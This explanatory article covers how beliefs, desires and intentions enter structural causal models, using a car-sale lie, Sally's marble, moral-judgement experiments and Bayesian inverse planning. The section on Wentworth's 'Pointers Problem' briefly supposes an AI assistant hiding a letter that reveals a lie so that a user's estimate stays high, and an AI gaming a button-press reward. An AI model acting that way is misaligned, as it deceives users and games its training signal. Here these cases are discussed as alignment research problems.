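# Mental states, intentions and other minds as variables in a human causal model

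## What does it mean to put a mind into a causal model?

A causal model is a mathematical description of which events bring about which others, and what would change if somebody intervened. The field goes back to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) lists computer science, econometrics, epidemiology and philosophy among the disciplines that have contributed since. Psychologists and economists also use causal models to describe how an ordinary person thinks the world works. These models have to include other people, who act on what they believe and want. For example, someone who buys a faulty car cares whether the seller knew about the fault. The car is equally broken either way, but he lied to her if he knew, and she was just unlucky if he didn't. A causal model of how she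 sees the sale therefore needs variables for his mental states and her own.

### Equations that someone can override

The models here are structural causal models (SCMs). An SCM has a list of variables, where a variable is anything that can take one of several values. The background (or exogenous) variables get their values from outside the model, which assigns a probability to each possible setting of these variables. Every other variable has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and the background variables. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

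*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) uses the example of a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes, M is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and Fire is 1 if the forest burns. In dry wood either cause is enough, so Fire = max(L, M). In wet wood the fire needs both, so Fire = min(L, M). The graph is the same in both cases, with one arrow to Fire from L and one from M, so it carries less information than the equations. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right side sets the left but not the reverse, so if a volcano sets the forest alight, it does not follow that anybody dropped a match.

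An ordinary SCM has a fixed list of variables, and no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. One can therefore solve its equations in order, causes before effects, and each setting of the background variables gives exactly one outcome. It is harder to say whether an ordinary SCM can represent people who reason about each other.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose that on 100 dry nights lightning strikes on 10 and the arsonist drops a match on 10, independently of each other. One night will have both, so the forest burns on 19. If the police lock up the arsonist, M = 0 replaces the equation for M, written do(M = 0), and the forest burns on 10 nights. Lightning is as frequent as before because the change travels only forward along the arrows.

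A counterfactual is about a case that has already happened. For example, the forest burned last night, and we want to know whether it would have burned if the arsonist had stayed at home. We first update the background on the fire. Of the 19 nights with a fire, 10 had lightning. We then replace M's equation with M = 0 and solve again with the updated background, which gives a fire in 10 cases out of 19, or about 53%. The same intervention gave 10% for a night we knew nothing about. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes the actual and imagined cases as parallel worlds joined by the background variables they share.

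In Halpern's model, the background value behind M stands for whatever psychological conditions lead the arsonist to drop his match, and the model takes that value as given. Putting his mind into the model means representing those conditions as explicit variables. The equation for M then makes dropping the match depend on whether he thinks the wood is dry and whether he wants a fire, and those two variables have causes of their own. Both are latent variables, meaning that the model uses them although nobody observes them directly. In *Reconstructing constructivism*, Gopnik and Wellman argue that children's everyday theories are causal representations of this sort, often with hidden entities, and that children use them to predict, plan and work out what would have happened otherwise.

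### A person's picture of the world

A structural causal model (SCM) can describe a forest or what somebody believes about forests. A model of somebody's beliefs can be accurate even if the beliefs are wrong. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) surveys research on such subjective models. One of its examples is a voter who sees interest rates and prices rise together and blames the central bank for the inflation that the bank is trying to fight. He votes based on his causal graph, even though one of its arrows is in the wrong place.

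To say that a person "has" a causal model is to make a claim about the pattern in her judgements and choices. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) makes this precise using her preferences over interventions, that is, which changes to the world she would rather have made. If those preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a causal model, a probability over its background variables and a utility for each outcome such that she always prefers the intervention with the higher expected utility. Halpern and Piermont also show when that causal model is unique. For example, if a buyer would pay a mechanic to replace a worn belt but would pay nothing for a coat of polish, her choices are evidence about which causal links her model contains.

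A buyer's causal model can include a variable for what the seller believes without implying that a particular patch of tissue in her brain holds that belief. *Intuitive Theories of Mind* (Goodman, Baker and colleagues, 2006) places its causal model of children's reasoning at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which describes what a mind can work out but not the process by which it does so. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) treats the neural level as a separate, complementary study of how a network of neurons might implement a given representation.

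Ambuehl and colleagues report that people's judgements usually move in the direction that the mathematics requires, but usually not far enough. Some judgements violate the mathematics outright. If a cause acts on an effect only through a middle variable, fixing that variable should make the cause irrelevant, yet participants in one experiment still rated the effect as more likely when the cause was present. Some of these errors may be sound reasoning in a richer model than the experimenter had in mind. In experiments that the survey covers, Park and Sloman asked about two effects of a single cause, such as sunglasses and long sleeves in a sunny place. Learning that one effect was absent lowered people's estimate of the other from 75.8 to 66.5 when the same mechanism produced both, but only from 75.1 to 72.0 when the mechanisms were separate. No account explains every such pattern, and an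 SCM of somebody's picture of the world is best treated as an idealisation that predicts the direction in which judgements change more reliably than the size of the change.

### Sally's marble

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. The standard illustration is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and go out to play. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for it when she returns. A child who considers only Sally's desire and the marble's real location will answer "the box". *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* explains that only a child who considers what Sally believes will answer "the basket". Three-year-olds have consistently failed the task across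 hundreds of replications, but researchers disagree about what this failure means. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that young children pass as often as older ones when the task does not require them to set aside their own knowledge.

Goodman and colleagues wrote the story as a causal network with five variables: where the toy is, whether Sally could see the move, where she thinks the toy is, what she wants, and where she looks. In one version, her belief always matches the toy's location, and the model predicts that she will look in the box. The other version adds an arrow to her belief from whether she could see the move. Her belief can then be false, and the model predicts that she will look in the basket.

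### The car sale

A model of a sale needs more than the model of Sally's story, because one person speaks and the other has to decide what to make of it. A seller offers a car for $5,000. The car is worth $6,000 to the buyer if it is sound and nothing if it has a certain fault. The seller may or may not know about the fault. He says something about the car's condition, and she decides whether to buy it. The table gives an equation for each variable and its values in two sales that end badly.

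| Variable | Meaning | Equation | A lie | An honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 if the car has the fault, 0 if it is sound | background: 1 for 20% of cars | 1 | 1 |
| K | probability the seller gives to a fault | F if he has had the car inspected (80% of sellers), otherwise 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| G | 1 if he wants the sale whatever she believes, 0 if he wants her to know what he knows | background: 1 for 25% of sellers | 1 | 0 |
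| S | 1 if he says the car is sound, 0 if he says it is faulty | 0 if G = 0 and K > 0.5, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | probability the buyer gives to the car being sound | 0.9 if S = 1, 0 if S = 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 1 if she buys | 1 if B > 5/6, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| O | her gain, in thousands of dollars | D × (1 − 6F) | −5 | −5 |

The fault, the inspection and the goal are independent of one another. Arrows run from F to K, from K and G to S, and then from S to B, B to D, and D to O. F also has a direct arrow to O, because the fault causes damage whatever anyone believes. There is no arrow from F to B, because the buyer cannot see the fault and learns about it only from what the seller says.

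Of 100 cars, 20 are faulty. Sixteen of their sellers know about the fault, and 12 of those 16 disclose it. The other 88 buyers hear "sound", which is true for 80 of them, so the probability that the car is sound is 80/88, or roughly 0.9. At the threshold of 5/6, a possible gain of $1,000 balances a possible loss of $5,000. If the seller had said nothing, she would have had only the base rate of 0.8, which is below the threshold, and should have walked away. His statement raises the probability enough for her to buy.

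What buyers gain from hearing "sound" depends on whether sellers choose to say it or are forced to. When sellers choose, buyers who hear it gain about $455 on average. Under the intervention do(S = 1), every seller says it and no buyer knows why. All 100 buyers then buy, 20 of them get a faulty car, and they lose $200 each on average.

The buyer who was told "sound" and got a faulty car may wonder whether she would have been warned if the seller had wanted her to know the truth. Eight sales in 100 look like hers. In four of them the seller knew about the fault and lied, and in the other four he had never had the car inspected. Changing G to 0 produces a warning only in the first four, so the probability that she would have been warned is 50%. Across all faulty cars, before the seller has said anything, the same change produces a warning in 16 cases out of 20. Her probability is lower because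 hearing "sound" makes it more likely that the seller had not had the car inspected. His words, the fault and the money she lost are the same in both columns of the table, so she cannot use them to tell whether he lied.

### Variables that are about other variables

K and B have arrows in and out like any other variable in the graph, but each is also about another variable in it. If the seller gives the fault a probability of 0.2 when the car has it, his belief is wrong in a way that the fault itself, or the $5,000, could not be. The arrows do not show what a belief is about. If a rival dealer persuades the seller that a sound car is faulty, this intervention on K cuts the arrow from F, but the seller's belief is still about F. He may also have a belief about D, whether the buyer will buy, which lies downstream of everything he says.

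A belief about a single fact seems to work like a fuel gauge, whose needle depends on the tank and can give a false reading. K in the table is little more than a gauge. Gauges need no special mathematics, so such a belief seems to need none either. The comparison looks weaker when the belief is richer or is about another mind.

The value of K is a single number because only one proposition matters in the example. Real sellers have beliefs about the rust, the price and the buyer, and about how these are related, and a list of separate numbers would leave out the relations. To grade blame, Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a richer object called an epistemic state, which is roughly a set of possible situations with a probability for each. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and nobody knows which one of the rifles has live bullets, the man with the live bullets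 bears full responsibility for the death, while each of the ten bears a blame of 1/10. This epistemic state is outside the causal model and affects the verdict on an action without causing the action, whereas K has to do both.

It is also unclear whether an intention is a variable. The table includes the seller's goal and belief, but not what he meant to bring about by saying "sound". That intention may need its own variable between G and S. Or it may already be in the equation for S, which specifies what he would have said if he had believed or wanted something else. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definitions.

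The last difficulty is in the equation for B. The buyer's 0.9 depends on how many sellers inspect their cars and how many are honest, so it already contains a small model of the seller. If the seller chooses his words according to how he expects her to take them, his choice depends on a model of her, which includes her model of him. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) handles one step of this in an SCM of a single encounter between two agents, by separating what the other agent knows from what the first agent thinks it knows. Chandra and colleagues hold that a single causal network can represent "Alice thinks" but not "Alice thinks Bob thinks", because the second requires one inference inside another. A variable can store the result of the buyer's reasoning about sellers, but that result can go out of date. If every seller came to care only about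 the sale, the word "sound" would carry no information, and her credence should fall back to 0.8, below the point at which she buys. But the equation for B would still return 0.9 until someone recalculated it.

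## Do human values depend on what people believed and intended?

The car buyer loses $5,000 whether the seller lied to her or made an honest mistake. If she cared only about outcomes, the difference would not matter to her. Psychologists and economists have tested whether it matters to people, using cases that have the same outcome but differ in what someone believed or wanted.

A seller can also lie to a buyer and still leave her better off. Suppose a rival dealer has convinced a seller that his car is faulty when it is actually sound. The seller wants the money, so he tells the buyer the car is sound, and she gains $1,000 from the purchase. The seller can believe the car is sound or faulty, and the car can be either, which gives four cases. People's judgements of these cases show whether they go by the seller's belief, the outcome or both.

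### Same harm, different minds

Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind*, used this two-by-two design while scanning people's brains. In one of the stories used in this research, a woman called Grace puts a substance in her friend's coffee. Both what she believes it is and what it actually is vary between sugar and poison, so she may poison her friend by accident or try to poison her and fail. Tsoi (2018) notes that young children judge such stories mostly by the outcome, while older children judge accidents less harshly once they can take beliefs into account.

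Adults also take the outcome into account. Young (2011) describes a "moral luck" asymmetry: people usually think worse of Grace if she poisons her friend by accident than if she believed the same thing and did no harm. But in the accident her belief is also false, so the harsher verdict might be a response to the harm or to the mistake.

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) separated belief from desire, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes an action intentional. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, she either thinks the heat will reach it or doesn't, and the partner either is burned or lets go in time. There were eight stories with eight versions each, or 64 scenarios. For each question, 160 people each rated eight scenarios on a seven-point scale. The table gives the share of the variation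 in average ratings within a story that each factor explained.

| Question | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief matters most for every question, and the outcome matters little except when people are asked about blame or punishment. Cushman finds it intuitive that belief matters so much. Someone who serves a guest a cake he believes is poisonous does wrong even if he doesn't wish to harm the guest, while someone who only hopes the cake is poisonous, without believing it, does not.

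In a third experiment the hand always burned, but sometimes Jenny wasn't the cause, because her partner had let go of her metal and picked up a different hot piece. Whether the agent caused the harm now explained 56% of the variation in blame, and belief explained only 25%. People who had tried to cause harm received less blame if the victim was harmed some other way than if nobody was harmed. The pattern for wrongness hardly changed. Cushman concludes that two processes are at work, one that starts from a harm and traces its cause, and one that starts from an action and evaluates the mental states behind it. If that is right, a model of these judgements needs separate variables for belief and desire, and must also represent how the harm came about, because a single variable for "intentional harm" would not capture the pattern.

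Outcomes may have their small effect on wrongness partly by changing what people infer about the agent's mental states. *Mental States* (Kupfer, 2026) describes a "backwards inference" in which people see a bad outcome and conclude that the agent had worse mental states. For the car buyer this inference is sound, because once the fault appears, the probability that the seller lied rises from 4 in 88, or about 5%, to 50%. Cushman's stories state the agent's belief, which should leave less room for such guessing. There is also evidence that harm affects judgments directly. *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* (Patil, Calò and colleagues, 2017) found that the severity of people's judgments varied with how strongly their "empathy for pain" brain network responded to harmful outcomes.

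In *Testing theories of fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) studied whether intentions affect how people treat each other when money is at stake. They used the moonlighting game, in which a first player can treat a second player kindly or unkindly and the second can then reward or punish the first. The second player might be responding to the first player's intentions, or might simply dislike how the money has ended up. Cox, Sadiraj and Sadiraj, in *Implications of Trust, Fear, and Reciprocity for Modeling Economic Behavior*, use three games to separate these motives. Falk and colleagues instead compared moves chosen by the first player with moves made by a random device, so that the second player could face the same unfair split with nobody responsible for it. *Testing Theories of Fairness*, the working-paper version, reports that the intentions players attributed to each other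 mattered for both punishing and rewarding. Models of fairness that included only intentions or only the distribution of money did not fit the data, while models with both did.

### Ten societies

Most of this evidence comes from large industrial societies. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) presented matched stories to 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural Western community. The stories covered theft, hitting someone, poisoning a village well and breaking a food taboo. In one version of the theft story, a man steals a bag, and in another he mistakes it for his own. Other versions left the intention out and gave the man a motive, or a reason not to do it. Participants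 rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment and what others would think of him.

Barrett and colleagues found that, in the ten societies taken together, a bad intention or motive multiplied the odds of a verdict one step harsher on a five-point scale by about 5. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning the well and 1.5 for the food taboo. Dungan and Young (2019), in *Asking 'why?' enhances theory of mind when evaluating harm*, describe a similar contrast in earlier research, where intent affects judgements of assault more than judgements of incest. Barrett and colleagues found the largest effects of intent in the two Western samples and no significant overall effect in two societies, the Himba and the Yasawans of Fiji.

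In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the ratings can be compared, because ideas such as "bad person" and "on purpose" may not be similar enough across cultures. The Yasawans gave nearly the same mild rating to every act, and Sperber suspects that they may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale each time. The theft in the story also takes place between strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know each other. In a reply, Barrett accepts that differences in interpretation could account for some or even all of the variation, but he defends the study for providing systematic data that later work can explain.

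Sperber's objection weakens the evidence that the Yasawans disregard intentions, but it does not show that everyone weighs them alike. People in the region also reportedly have a norm against speculating about other people's reasons. Such a norm makes sense only among people who could otherwise do it, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that people everywhere have theory of mind but do not always use it in moral judgement. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form, that many people's values depend on mental states by an amount that varies with the society and the offence. Weights measured in Los Angeles would probably be wrong for Fijians, even if the list of variables was right.

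### When the variable is missing

The buyer's values can now go into her model. Suppose that being lied to is as bad for her as losing another $1,000. As a rough test, count it as a lie if the seller says "sound" while giving the fault a probability above one half. Her utility, in thousands of dollars, is then

u = O − L, where L = 1 if S = 1 and K > 0.5, and L = 0 otherwise.

The outcome is worth −6 to her if she was lied to and −5 if the mistake was honest. A sound car from the man who tried to cheat her is worth 0 to her, because the bargain adds 1 and the insult subtracts 1.

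If we delete the seller's belief K and his goal G from the model, the remaining variables F, S, B, D and O have the same values in the lie and in the mistake. No function of them can then return −6 for the lie and −5 for the mistake. This is worse than the buyer not knowing what the seller believed. If K is in the model, she can average over its possible values. Half of the sellers in cases like hers lied, so her expected utility is −5.5. Without K she can't take this average, and u is undefined.

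*The Pointers Problem* (2020), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, makes the general argument that human values depend on latent variables in people's models of the world. It considers an idealised person who has a causal model of the world and picks the action a with the highest expected utility, E[u(X) | do(A = a)], where X stands for all the variables in her model. Most of those variables are latent. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. They care about the actual state of these things, not just their own estimates of it. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. Some latent variables may also correspond to nothing in the world. If a person values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it makes no sense to ask whether the world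 satisfies that value.

An AI meant to respect these values could aim to maximise the person's own estimate of how well things are going. A buyer who has just heard "sound" thinks there is about a 5% chance that the seller lied, which lowers her expected utility by $45. If a mechanic writes to tell her that the seller knew about the fault, an assistant that maximises her estimate has a reason to hide the letter. The AI could instead aim to maximise the actual value of u, but then it needs to know what K refers to in the world, and its own model may describe the seller in quite different terms. Wentworth describes a dilemma in which the AI's predictions may be wrong if it adopts the human's model, but a better model may not contain the variables the human cares about.

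Wentworth thinks some latent variables correspond to real patterns. An alien with very different concepts could still notice that looking at one tree reveals something about other trees. Beliefs seem more like trees than ghosts, since anyone who knows that Sally didn't see the marble move can predict that she will look in the basket. It is less clear that "he knew" refers to one definite state. A seller who heard a strange noise and decided not to investigate might or might not count as knowing, and the threshold of one half in L is arbitrary.

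### Whose model should count?

Commenters on Wentworth's post disagreed about how much of this problem an outsider has to solve. One argued that an AI should adopt the person's beliefs along with her utility function. If she would trust the AI's better model after seeing the evidence, an AI that started from her beliefs would come to trust it too, so it would lose nothing by starting there. The relevant beliefs are those she would endorse on reflection, and people already have practice revising what they care about when something they cherish turns out not to exist. Wentworth agreed that the person's own standards matter for the hard cases, but he expected a general method for matching variables between models to work most of the time.

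Another commenter pointed out that people learn, so a person's "wrong model" is better seen as a starting point that contains many hypotheses. Her utility is defined on a small set of basic states, and each hypothesis about how the world works comes with a map from its own states to the basic ones. The buyer could hold one theory on which sellers reason carefully and another on which they deceive themselves. Each would need a map showing which of its states count as "he knew", so that her utility is defined under both. The commenter said it was an open question what she could learn when two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations.

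Another, more practical objection was that a capable AI will understand what people mean by ordinary words. Wentworth replied that understanding isn't enough. If training rewards an AI for how often a person presses a button, it may understand exactly what she wants and still do whatever gets the button pressed. Later commenters found the worry less pressing because language models follow everyday requests so well. That is good evidence that a model can represent "the seller lied", but weaker evidence that training has made the model's goals depend on the lie itself rather than on whether anyone notices it.

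### Honesty as a means and as an end

Wentworth's utility function gives a number but not the reasons behind it. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that these reasons make values predictable. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because a scorpion threatens other things the cousin surely values. Similarly, an observer who sees Miriam get a flu shot and records only that she likes being vaccinated has missed that she wants to avoid the flu.

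He proposes to compute such values on a causal Bayesian network, meaning a causal graph with probabilities, that represents the person's own view of the world. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake and the sum runs over the outcomes x that o affects. The impact on x is the expected value of x if o happens minus its expected value if o does not. De Font-Reaulx recommends calculating both with interventions, so that o does not count as evidence about its own causes.

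In the car sale, this means an honest seller is valuable to the buyer in two ways. Suppose she keeps buying whenever she hears "sound". If every seller wants her to know the truth, 16 of 100 cars come with a warning, and she buys 80 sound cars and 4 faulty ones, for an average gain of $600 per car offered. If every seller only wants the sale, they all say "sound" and she again loses $200 on average. Honesty is therefore worth $800 per car offered to her as a means, even if r is zero. r accounts separately for the $1,000 in utility that she would lose from a lie.

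Experiments that match outcomes isolate r only if they match every consequence the judge has in mind. Someone who condemns a failed poisoner, for example, may be thinking of the harm the poisoner could do later. The evidence that people value honest minds for their own sake is therefore weaker than the evidence that their judgements depend on mental states. The model needs variables for mental states whether or not people value honest minds for their own sake.

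De Font-Reaulx proposes the formula but does not test it on people. The formula takes the person's outcomes and basic values as given, so it can extend known values to new cases but cannot settle what "he knew" refers to. It can also reproduce a value that rests on a mistake. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a man who values smoking only because he believes it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke. Similarly, the buyer who paid $5,000 for the car wanted it only because she believed it was sound.

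## How does a model get from beliefs and desires to actions, and back?

A stranger who watched the buyer pay $5,000 would have to infer from the purchase what she believed and wanted. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this task to vision. Computer graphics produces an image from a scene, and vision has to recover the scene from the image. Similarly, planning produces an action from a goal and a situation, so understanding an action means running a planner in reverse. The approach that grew out of this idea is called Bayesian theory of mind because it uses Bayes' rule to infer beliefs and desires from actions. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, describes it as the mainstream way to model uncertainty in theory of mind research.

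### From what he sees to what he does

The standard example is a hungry student leaving his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit his campus, but only two spots are available for them to park. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot. A building hides the far spot, which may hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses three steps to model how this situation leads to his walk.

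He first forms a percept, which contains everything in his line of sight and so depends on where the trucks are and where he is standing.

He then updates his belief. Let b(y) be the probability he gave to an arrangement y of the trucks before looking, and let P(o | x, y) be the probability of seeing o from position x if y is the true arrangement. His new belief is

b′(y) ∝ P(o | x, y) × b(y),

where ∝ means that the right-hand sides are rescaled to add up to 1. At the office door, every arrangement without the Korean truck in the near spot drops out. If he later walks round the building and finds the Lebanese truck, all of the probability moves to a single arrangement.

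Finally he plans. Eating at each truck has some utility for him, and every step he walks costs a little. The expected utility EU(a) of an action a averages over the arrangements he thinks possible and assumes that he will act sensibly afterwards. The probability that he takes action a is

P(a | b, u) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′)),

where b is his belief, u is his set of utilities and the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to him. This is the softmax rule, and β is its rationality parameter. If β is 0, he picks at random. If one of two actions is better by one unit of utility, he takes it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 92% of the time when β is 2.5. As β grows, he almost always takes the best action.

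Artificial intelligence researchers developed this kind of planner for agents that must take a series of actions without seeing the full state of the world, a problem called a partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, the student may walk round the building just to look, even without a separate desire for information, because what he sees could lead him to a better lunch.

### Running it backwards

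Suppose the student walks past the Korean truck and heads behind the building. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the far spot holds either the Mexican truck or nothing. Eating his favourite food adds 10 to the student's utility, and eating the other adds 5. Walking to the near spot subtracts 1, walking to the far spot subtracts 3, and going to the far spot and back to the near one subtracts 5. He starts out either confident that the Mexican truck is there, giving it a probability of 0.9, or doubtful, giving it 0.1. Before the student moves, the observer gives each of the four combinations of belief and favourite food a probability of 0.25. β is 1.

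A confident lover of Mexican food expects 0.9 × (10 − 3) + 0.1 × (5 − 5) = 6.3 from going to look, and 5 − 1 = 4 from stopping at the Korean truck. The softmax rule then gives a 91% chance that he goes to look. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the 25% he started with and rescales:

P(b, u | a) ∝ P(a | b, u) × P(b, u).

| Favourite | His probability for the Mexican truck | EU of looking | EU of stopping | Chance he looks | Observer's probability after he looks |
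|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 0.9 | 6.3 | 4 | 90.9% | 92.7% |
| Mexican | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Korean | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Korean | 0.1 | 5 | 9 | 1.8% | 1.8% |

After watching one short walk, the observer is about 96% sure that the student prefers Mexican food and about 95% sure that he expected to find it. The full model of Baker and colleagues multiplies in two more factors, the probability of the percept given the situation and the probability of the new belief given the percept and the old belief. The observer can then also infer what is in parts of the scene that only the student can see.

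The conclusions about belief and desire depend on each other. If a Mexican lunch were worth 100 to the student, he would expect 9.7 from looking even if he were doubtful, so the walk would reveal almost nothing about his belief. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) make the same point with Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it closed. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been nearly certain it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he probably knew it was closed and came to use the drop box. Many combinations of belief and desire fit the same act, so what an observer infers depends heavily on their prior assumptions.

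### What a belief variable can contain

The student's belief in this example is a single number, like the seller's K in the car sale. Other models represent belief in simpler or richer ways. In Goodman and colleagues' network for the Sally story, her belief is 0 if she thinks the toy is in its original place and 1 if she thinks it is in the new one. These two values are enough to predict where she looks, but they can't represent a person who is unsure.

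A credence can represent doubt about one proposition, but a list of credences leaves out how the propositions depend on each other. Suppose somebody is looking for a key and thinks each of two boxes has a 0.5 probability of containing one. If he believes there is only one key, he is certain that it is in one of the boxes. If he believes there might be two keys, placed independently, he thinks there is a 25% chance that both boxes are empty. The credences are the same either way, but he should be more willing to walk over to the boxes if he believes there is only one key.

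Baker and colleagues therefore make the value of the belief variable a whole probability distribution over possible states of the world. One variable can then hold the seller's related beliefs about the rust, the price and the buyer together. The number of states grows quickly, though. One of their experiments has three food carts in three places, two of which may be open or closed, so there are already 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 states. Ten unrelated yes-or-no facts make 1,024. A distribution over states of the physical world also leaves out what other people believe, which needs further structure.

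Such a distribution can be used to judge whether ordinary statements about belief are true. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025) defines "the player believes the red key is in box 1" as true if the states with the key in box 1 have a total probability above some threshold. "The player knows" adds the condition that the key really is there. On this definition, if a rival convinces a seller that his car is faulty when it isn't, the seller believes that it is faulty but doesn't know that it is. The threshold is arbitrary, as it was in the test for a lie.

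### Two theories of Sally

The belief variable also needs the right equation. Goodman and colleagues wrote two networks for Sally's story that differ in this equation. They call a child a copy theorist if, in the child's network, Sally's belief always matches the toy's location, and a perspective theorist if her belief depends on what she could see.

Both networks contain a variable B for Sally's belief. In the copy network its equation is B = W, where W is the location of the toy. One could delete B, draw the arrow straight from W to where she looks, and get the same predictions. In the perspective network, B equals W if Sally saw the move. If she didn't, she keeps her old belief with probability 1 − γ. The parameter γ covers everything outside the story that might have changed her mind, such as a sister who told her. In both networks she wants the toy with probability 1 − ε. If she does,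 she goes where she thinks it is; otherwise she goes to either place with equal probability.

When Sally misses the move, the chance that she looks in the box is 1 − ε/2 in the copy network and γ(1 − ε) + ε/2 in the perspective network. The priors in Goodman and colleagues' simulations average 1/11 for ε and 1/6 for γ, which gives about 95% for the copy network and 20% for the perspective network. The perspective theorist therefore expects Sally to look in the basket with a probability of about 80%.

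Given these numbers, surprises matter more to the copy theorist than to the perspective theorist. The copy theorist gives a probability of less than 5% to Sally going to the basket, and if Sally does go there, the child can only suppose that she wanted something other than the toy. The perspective theorist gives a probability of 20% to Sally going to the box, and if Sally does go there, the child can suppose that somebody told her where the toy was.

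The copy theory is simpler because it has no γ. Bayesian model comparison penalises an extra parameter unless it improves the fit enough. Goodman and colleagues simulated a child whose experience comes in rounds of 27 events. In 20 of them the other person saw the move, in six she didn't but looked in the right place anyway, and in one she acted on a false belief. The copy theory was more probable at first, but the perspective theory became more probable as the rounds accumulated. A child who starts out with the wrong theory may therefore be reasoning well from limited evidence, although this conclusion depends on a guess about what children see.

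To test the idea, an experimenter read two picture books to 49 children aged three and four. In one book, Sally looks in the basket. In the other, a boy goes straight to the place where his cookie now is, although he didn't see anyone move it. Of the 45 children who passed a memory check, 15 predicted the new location both times, 20 predicted the old location both times and 10 switched. All 10 switched after an outcome they hadn't predicted, and they went from the new location (the copy theorist's answer) to the old one (the perspective theorist's). Copy theorists more often explained what happened by desire ("that's where she wants to look"), and perspective theorists more often by belief or by what the character had seen or heard.

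Confusion does not easily explain the one-way switching, since the perspective theorists also met surprises and kept their predictions. But the finding rests on ten children. The comparison also uses two networks specified in advance, so it does not show how a child comes up with the second one.

### How well the model predicts people's judgements

Baker and colleagues tested their model by asking people to judge animated students. In the first experiment, 16 people from a university subject pool watched a student take different routes past buildings. They rated how much he liked each food truck and what he had expected, before setting off, to find in the far parking spot. When he found the Lebanese truck there and turned back to the Korean one, participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best, although no Mexican truck appeared in the scene.

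In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw only the student's path and knew the order of his preferences. They had to work out where three food carts stood. If the student looks into the north hall, walks on to the west hall and then comes back north, his second choice is probably in the north, his third in the east and his first in the west, but closed.

The researchers compared the full model with three reduced ones. The first assumes that the student always knows where every truck is, which makes it equivalent to the copy theory. The second assumes that he doesn't mind how far he walks. The third has no mental states and predicts people's ratings from cues such as whether he moves towards a truck, with weights fitted to each experiment. The table gives the typical correlation between predictions and average human ratings, for scenarios they had not used to fit the model.

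| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Taking false beliefs out of the model also worsens its predictions about desires, which is expected if people infer beliefs and desires together, as in the worked example. The effort of walking also matters, because a student who can look behind the building without effort reveals little by looking.

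The motion cues match the full model on beliefs, so one column shouldn't be given too much weight. However, their predictions fall mostly into two clusters, and they do worst on desires. The full model is also limited on desires, because nearly all of its success comes from telling apart seven broad types of scenario. Within a type, its finer predictions had no detectable relation to people's ratings. The ratings are also averages over people, so the results don't show that any one person reasons this way. The researchers claim only that people's conclusions match those of a joint inference, and leave open how people reach them.

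### Choosing for a reason

In the table of equations for the car sale, a seller who wants only the sale says the car is "sound" whatever he knows about it. The equation doesn't represent his reason for saying so. Jern and Kemp (2011), in *Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams*, ask whether a plain Bayesian network, in which each variable has only a table of probabilities given its direct causes, can represent a reason.

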